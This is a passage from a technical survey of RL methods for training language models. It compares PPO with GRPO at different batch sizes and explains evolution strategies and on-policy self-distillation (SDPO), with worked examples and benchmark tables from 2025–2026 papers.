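| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, PPO's lead over GRPO in small batches disappeared as batches grew. At 1,024 rollouts, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic and matched the other two. On terminal tasks, where a rollout could run to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, PPO still led by 4.6 to 5.9 points at 512 rollouts.

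Wei and colleagues tested the effect of length more cleanly on simulated control tasks, where they could change the number of actions and keep the task the same. On Pendulum, the task of swinging a pole upright, GRPO needed 4 rollouts per update to overtake PPO with α = 0.1 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. On the more complex HalfCheetah task with 200 actions, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 rollouts, the largest batch tested.

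Wei and colleagues also measured the gradients on the control tasks, using about two million rollouts to estimate the true direction. On HalfCheetah, GRPO's ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions. PPO's gradients pointed less accurately than GRPO's on average but were usually less noisy, as the theory assumes. PPO performed almost as well with λ = 1 as with α = 1.5, so on these tasks a critic used only as a baseline could be just as useful.

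Critics also save compute mainly when batches are small. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. Pretraining the critic took about 50 more GPU-hours, which would bring PPO's total to about 141. With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18 to 29% less compute.

Several features of the design limit these conclusions. All runs in a setting made the same number of updates at the same learning rate, so larger batches also meant more training data. The terminal results come from one training run per configuration, so they do not account for run-to-run variance. The mathematics and terminal tasks differ in model, subject and training method as well as length, so only the control tasks isolate the effect of length. Each language-model setting used a single starting model, so larger policies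 or smaller critics might change the batch size at which GRPO catches up. The compute estimates exclude idle GPU time, so they omit some of the time lost waiting for slow rollouts, which is one of the main reasons for reconsidering critics.

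## 2025 to 2026: evolution strategies and self-distillation as alternatives

Critics and group baselines estimate how much credit to give a response or token for its reward. Two alternatives from 2025 and 2026 avoid this estimate. Evolution strategies (ES) make random changes to the model's parameters and score each changed model as a whole. Self-distillation shows the model an answer or an error message after it has responded, then uses the model's revised predictions as a target for every token.

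### How evolution strategies work

ES dates from the 1960s. By 2017 researchers had used it to train networks with up to a few million parameters, but random search over billions of parameters seemed hopelessly inefficient. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless applied it to every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion. One iteration goes like this:

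1. The trainer draws N lists of random numbers, ε_1 to ε_N. Each list has one number per parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The trainer adds σε_n to the parameters θ, where σ is a small constant. This gives N slightly different models.
3. Each perturbed model answers the same prompts and earns an average reward R_n.
4. The trainer subtracts the mean of the N rewards and divides by their standard deviation, which gives Z_n.
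5. The trainer moves the original parameters along the weighted average of the perturbations:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ_n Z_n ε_n

where α is the learning rate. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, both at 0, and its reward is 0.5 plus the first parameter. The second has no effect. With σ = 0.1 and four perturbations, the results might be:

| Perturbation ε | Perturbed parameters | Reward | Z |
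|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (−0.05, 0.1) | 0.45 | −0.63 |
| (0.5, −1.5) | (0.05, −0.15) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (−0.1, −0.05) | 0.40 | −1.26 |

The average of Zε is (0.79, −0.08), so with α = 0.05 the parameters move to about (0.040, −0.004). The second parameter moves purely by chance. The reward rises to 0.54.

The update is a form of REINFORCE that samples parameters instead of responses. ES maximises E[ R(θ + σε) ], the average reward of the perturbed models. The log-derivative identity gives its gradient as E[ R(θ + σε) ε ]/σ, and the update subtracts the mean reward as a baseline. Qiu and colleagues absorb the factor 1/σ into the learning rate.

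The trainer needs only each model's total score, so it does not have to differentiate through the network or decide which token caused a success. Qiu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling tokens. They also stored only each perturbation's random seed and regenerated the noise one layer at a time, so training takes little more memory than running the model. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter policy take about 14 GB, an eighteenth of the 252 GB calculated earlier for PPO with four full-size models.

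### Where the variance reappears

ES replaces the noise of sampling tokens with the noise of sampling directions in parameter space. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate its size for a reward that changes linearly near the current parameters. The update moves an average distance of α along the gradient, however many perturbations the trainer uses. At right angles to the gradient, it moves about

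α √((d − 1)/N)

where d is the number of parameters. With 4 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the sideways movement is about 11,500 times the useful movement, and halving it takes four times as many perturbations. Training can still work if the reward hardly changes in most of the sideways directions.

Dailey and colleagues found that the model can improve even when every perturbed model scores worse than the original. Suppose a model has a million parameters, the gradient has length 10, and downward curvature lowers the reward by 0.1m² for a move of length m. With noise scale σ = 0.001, every perturbation has a length close to 1, so curvature lowers its reward by about 0.1. The gradient changes the reward by only about 0.01, so practically no perturbed model beats the original. But the drop from curvature is almost the same for all of them, so subtracting the mean reward removes it.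 With N = 30 perturbations and step size α = 0.0005, the update gains 0.005 in reward along the gradient. Its total length is about 0.09, so it loses only 0.0008 to curvature.

The researchers saw this pattern with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task in which the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Smaller perturbations sometimes produced better models than the original, but training progressed much more slowly with them. Updating the model with only the best of 30 perturbations, scaled down to the size of a normal update, also did worse than using the weighted average.

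### Results on Countdown and their baselines

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, giving each method the same number of scored samples. They ran ES with 30 perturbations and the same hyperparameters for every model, but tuned the KL coefficient and learning rate of PPO and GRPO separately for each model.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, 30 responses | ES |
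|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers, with four runs per setting. The final reward was about 0.9 for both methods, but its standard deviation across runs was 0.004 to 0.008 for ES and 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, while ES did not, even though it had no KL penalty.

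ES's large lead over GRPO on Countdown probably reflects a weak GRPO baseline. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES code but a different implementation of GRPO. Llama-3.2-1B reached 15.2% with ES, close to the earlier result, but 37.6% with GRPO, nearly three times the earlier figure. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. GRPO also scored higher in five of the six comparisons on three mathematics datasets, by at most 4.1 points.

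### Similar accuracy, different parameter changes

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared ES with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using 200 training prompts per task and no KL penalty.

| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 iterations | ES, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
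| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

ES scored higher with 300 iterations but used far more compute. Hoy and colleagues estimate that ES used 3.7 times as much compute as GRPO with 100 iterations and 11 times as much with 300. Their GRPO total includes a reference model, which training without a KL penalty does not need, and leaving it out raises the ratio for 100 iterations to about 5. ES also generated 600,000 responses in 100 iterations, about 15 times as many as GRPO, so the gap in training time could be larger than the gap in compute if generation is the bottleneck.

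After training on all four tasks in turn, with 100 ES iterations per task, the ES model was 173 units from the starting parameters and the GRPO model was 1.84 units away. The two models had moved in almost perpendicular directions. Yet models part-way between the two sets of parameters performed about as well as either.

Random drift explains most of the distance. If the reward had no effect on the update, the expected squared distance after T iterations would be

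α²Td/N

With the study's settings, this gives 87 units after 100 iterations and 174 after 400, close to the measured 87.3 and 173.0. The useful part of the change is therefore tiny compared with the drift, although it produces all the improvement on the task.

### Forgetting

Drift that does not affect the trained task can still damage other abilities. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, scores rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found a clearer decline with ES on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Countdown accuracy had nearly levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed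 stable.

Stopping early limits this damage, because the squared drift grows with every iteration. By the formulas above, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of iterations would halve the squared drift without changing the total movement along the gradient, but it would double the compute.

The evidence that ES is more consistent between runs is also unclear. Hoy and colleagues repeated the sequence of tasks with three seeds. Just after training on mathematics, the standard deviation of the score was 0.4 points with ES and 5.9 with GRPO. But the untrained model's scores varied by 4.0 points in the GRPO runs and 0.35 in the ES runs, so evaluation may account for much of the difference. Countdown accuracy at the end of the sequence varied more with ES, by 8.8 points compared with 3.8 for GRPO.

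### Flatter solutions and fewer parameters

In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) criticise training on 200 examples as one fixed batch, and instead use shuffled small batches from the standard GSM8K training set. Each update has two passes. The first uses a population of perturbed models to find a direction that lowers the reward, then takes a step that way. The second evaluates another population around the new point and applies the resulting update to the original parameters. This favours regions where the reward stays high after small changes to the parameters.

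ESSAM averaged 78.3% on GSM8K, compared with 76.0% for plain evolution strategies (ES), 77.7% for PPO and 78.3% for GRPO. On average, it used 18 times less GPU memory than PPO and 10 times less than GRPO, but it saved no memory compared with plain ES. ESSAM's second population roughly doubles the number of responses per update. A variant with a smaller first population ran nearly twice as fast and averaged 78.0%.

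Changing fewer parameters should reduce the drift, because d is smaller. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) tests this on Countdown with Qwen3-8B. Training the full model raised accuracy from 29.2% to 58.7%, and training one well-chosen layer raised it to 52.4%, about 79% of that gain. The choice of layer matters, since two other layers reached only 32.0% and 35.3%.

ES may also preserve more variety than GRPO. In one test in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), continuing with ES after GRPO lowered average single-attempt accuracy from 47.1% to 46.6% but raised the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts from 77.0% to 78.5%.

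### A target for every token

ES uses even less detailed feedback than GRPO, since it reduces a model's performance on a whole batch to one number. On-policy distillation uses more detailed feedback. The policy (the student) writes a response, and a stronger model (the teacher) computes the probability it assigns to every possible next token at each position. The student is then trained to match these probabilities. The imitation experiment by Tang and Munos was an example.

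A developer training the strongest available model has no stronger teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, therefore use the same model in both roles. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), works like this:

1. The student writes several responses to a prompt x.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. If another response in the group succeeded, the trainer adds it to f as a sample solution.
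3. The model processes each original response again with f in its prompt. These new token probabilities are the teacher's predictions.
4. The trainer updates the student to reduce

Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ sg( π(·|x, f, y_<t) ) )

where sg means that the teacher's probabilities count as constants. The teacher generates no new text, so step 3 costs much less time than sampling another response.

The advantage of each possible next token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose a program should list the numbers below n, but the student wrote one that includes n. At the token where the error occurs, the student gave the wrong token a probability of 80% and the right one 20%. The teacher, which is the same model after seeing an error message, gives them 10% and 90%. The advantages are therefore −2.08 and +1.50, while tokens to which the teacher and student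 give the same probability get zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed response the same negative advantage.

SDPO also averages over the possible next tokens instead of relying on the sampled one, which removes one source of gradient noise. In practice, it treats the 100 most likely tokens individually and groups the rest. Like a token-level KL penalty, its loss does not account for how a token affects disagreements later in the response.

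### SDPO compared with GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO with pass/fail rewards, where the only feedback was a successful response from the same group. The table shows the best accuracy reached within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
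| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO leads by a little over 3 points on average, but by only about 1 point without the Olmo3 chemistry result.

The gain was larger on the 131 programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, where the environment returned error messages and failed tests. Averaged over three seeds, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. Training and validation used the same problems, with half of each problem's tests available during training. The scores therefore measure learning on these problems more than transfer to new ones.

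The extra feedback and the token-level targets both helped. With its advantages averaged into one number per response, SDPO still beat GRPO but did worse than the full version. Error messages alone gave 39.9% after 60 steps, sample solutions alone 42.6%, and both together 48.3%. Also showing the teacher the student's failed attempt lowered the combined score to 44.5%, because the teacher tended to repeat the attempt.

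Error messages can provide a training signal before the policy has solved a problem, when every response in a GRPO group earns zero reward. Hübotter and colleagues used this signal to train with SDPO on individual, very hard problems, and SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback. It did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On Qwen3-0.6B, a mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO's advantages did much better than SDPO alone, but on the 8-billion-parameter model the same mixture did slightly worse.

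### A teacher that relies on hidden information

A teacher that has seen the solution may favour tokens that the student has no basis for choosing. Suppose half the hidden solutions to a problem begin with algebra and half with a diagram, and the teacher gives 90% probability to whichever opening it was shown. The student sees neither solution, so if the trainer minimises KL(teacher ‖ student), the student does best by matching the average of the teacher's distributions, 50% for each opening. This leaves a divergence of 0.37 nats that training cannot remove. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the general result and predicts that such training can make the student less certain.

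The same paper measures how much the teacher gains from hidden information. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued from partial solutions that had led to failure, it reached a correct answer 37% of the time on its own, 61% with only the final answer in its prompt, and 77% with the solution. Some of the advantage therefore comes from knowing where the reasoning has to end. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) gives examples of teacher feedback that refers to "the private reasoning DAG", which the student never receives.

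A teacher that performs better does not always produce a better student. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compares teachers that see the solution with teachers that see only the problem. Those that saw only the problem often did as well or better. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) varies what the teacher sees, from a full solution to unrelated material. One of its models, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse in every condition.

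Self-distillation may do the most harm to models that already reason at length. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, cites a test in which hidden information lowered these models' accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, as students learned to skip reasoning they needed. This casts doubt on whether SDPO's shorter responses, on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, are a benefit. Leaving out repetition saves compute, but a teacher given the answer may also leave out exploration and checking, and the student can learn to do the same.

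### A target that moves

In SDPO, the teacher changes whenever the student does, because they share parameters. Suppose the feedback raises the teacher's log-odds of a phrase by 0.5, whether or not the phrase helps. A student that starts at even odds and matches a frozen teacher ends with a 62% probability of using the phrase. If the teacher is always the current model, each match raises the target by another 0.5, and after ten rounds the probability is over 99%.

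Hübotter and colleagues tested several ways to make the teacher change more slowly. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench over the first 90 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen starting model | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Moving average of the student | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Mixture of current and starting models | 50.6% | 45.6% |

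Training with the current model as teacher eventually diverged. All three remedies need a second set of weights, so they bring back the extra memory use of a reference model. They also resemble the fixed and moving references used with KL penalties. The frozen teacher did nearly as well as the others, which suggests that most of the benefit came from stopping the feedback loop rather than from improving the teacher.

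Small shifts can still accumulate with a slow teacher. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) reports that limiting the teacher's influence token by token recovered little of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar problems. Its method adds a penalty for moving away from a periodically updated checkpoint.

Venkatraman and colleagues note that matching a teacher changes which policy is optimal. Their privileged critic avoids this problem, but it cannot use an error message produced by the response it is judging. SDPO can use that message, though its objective is biased.
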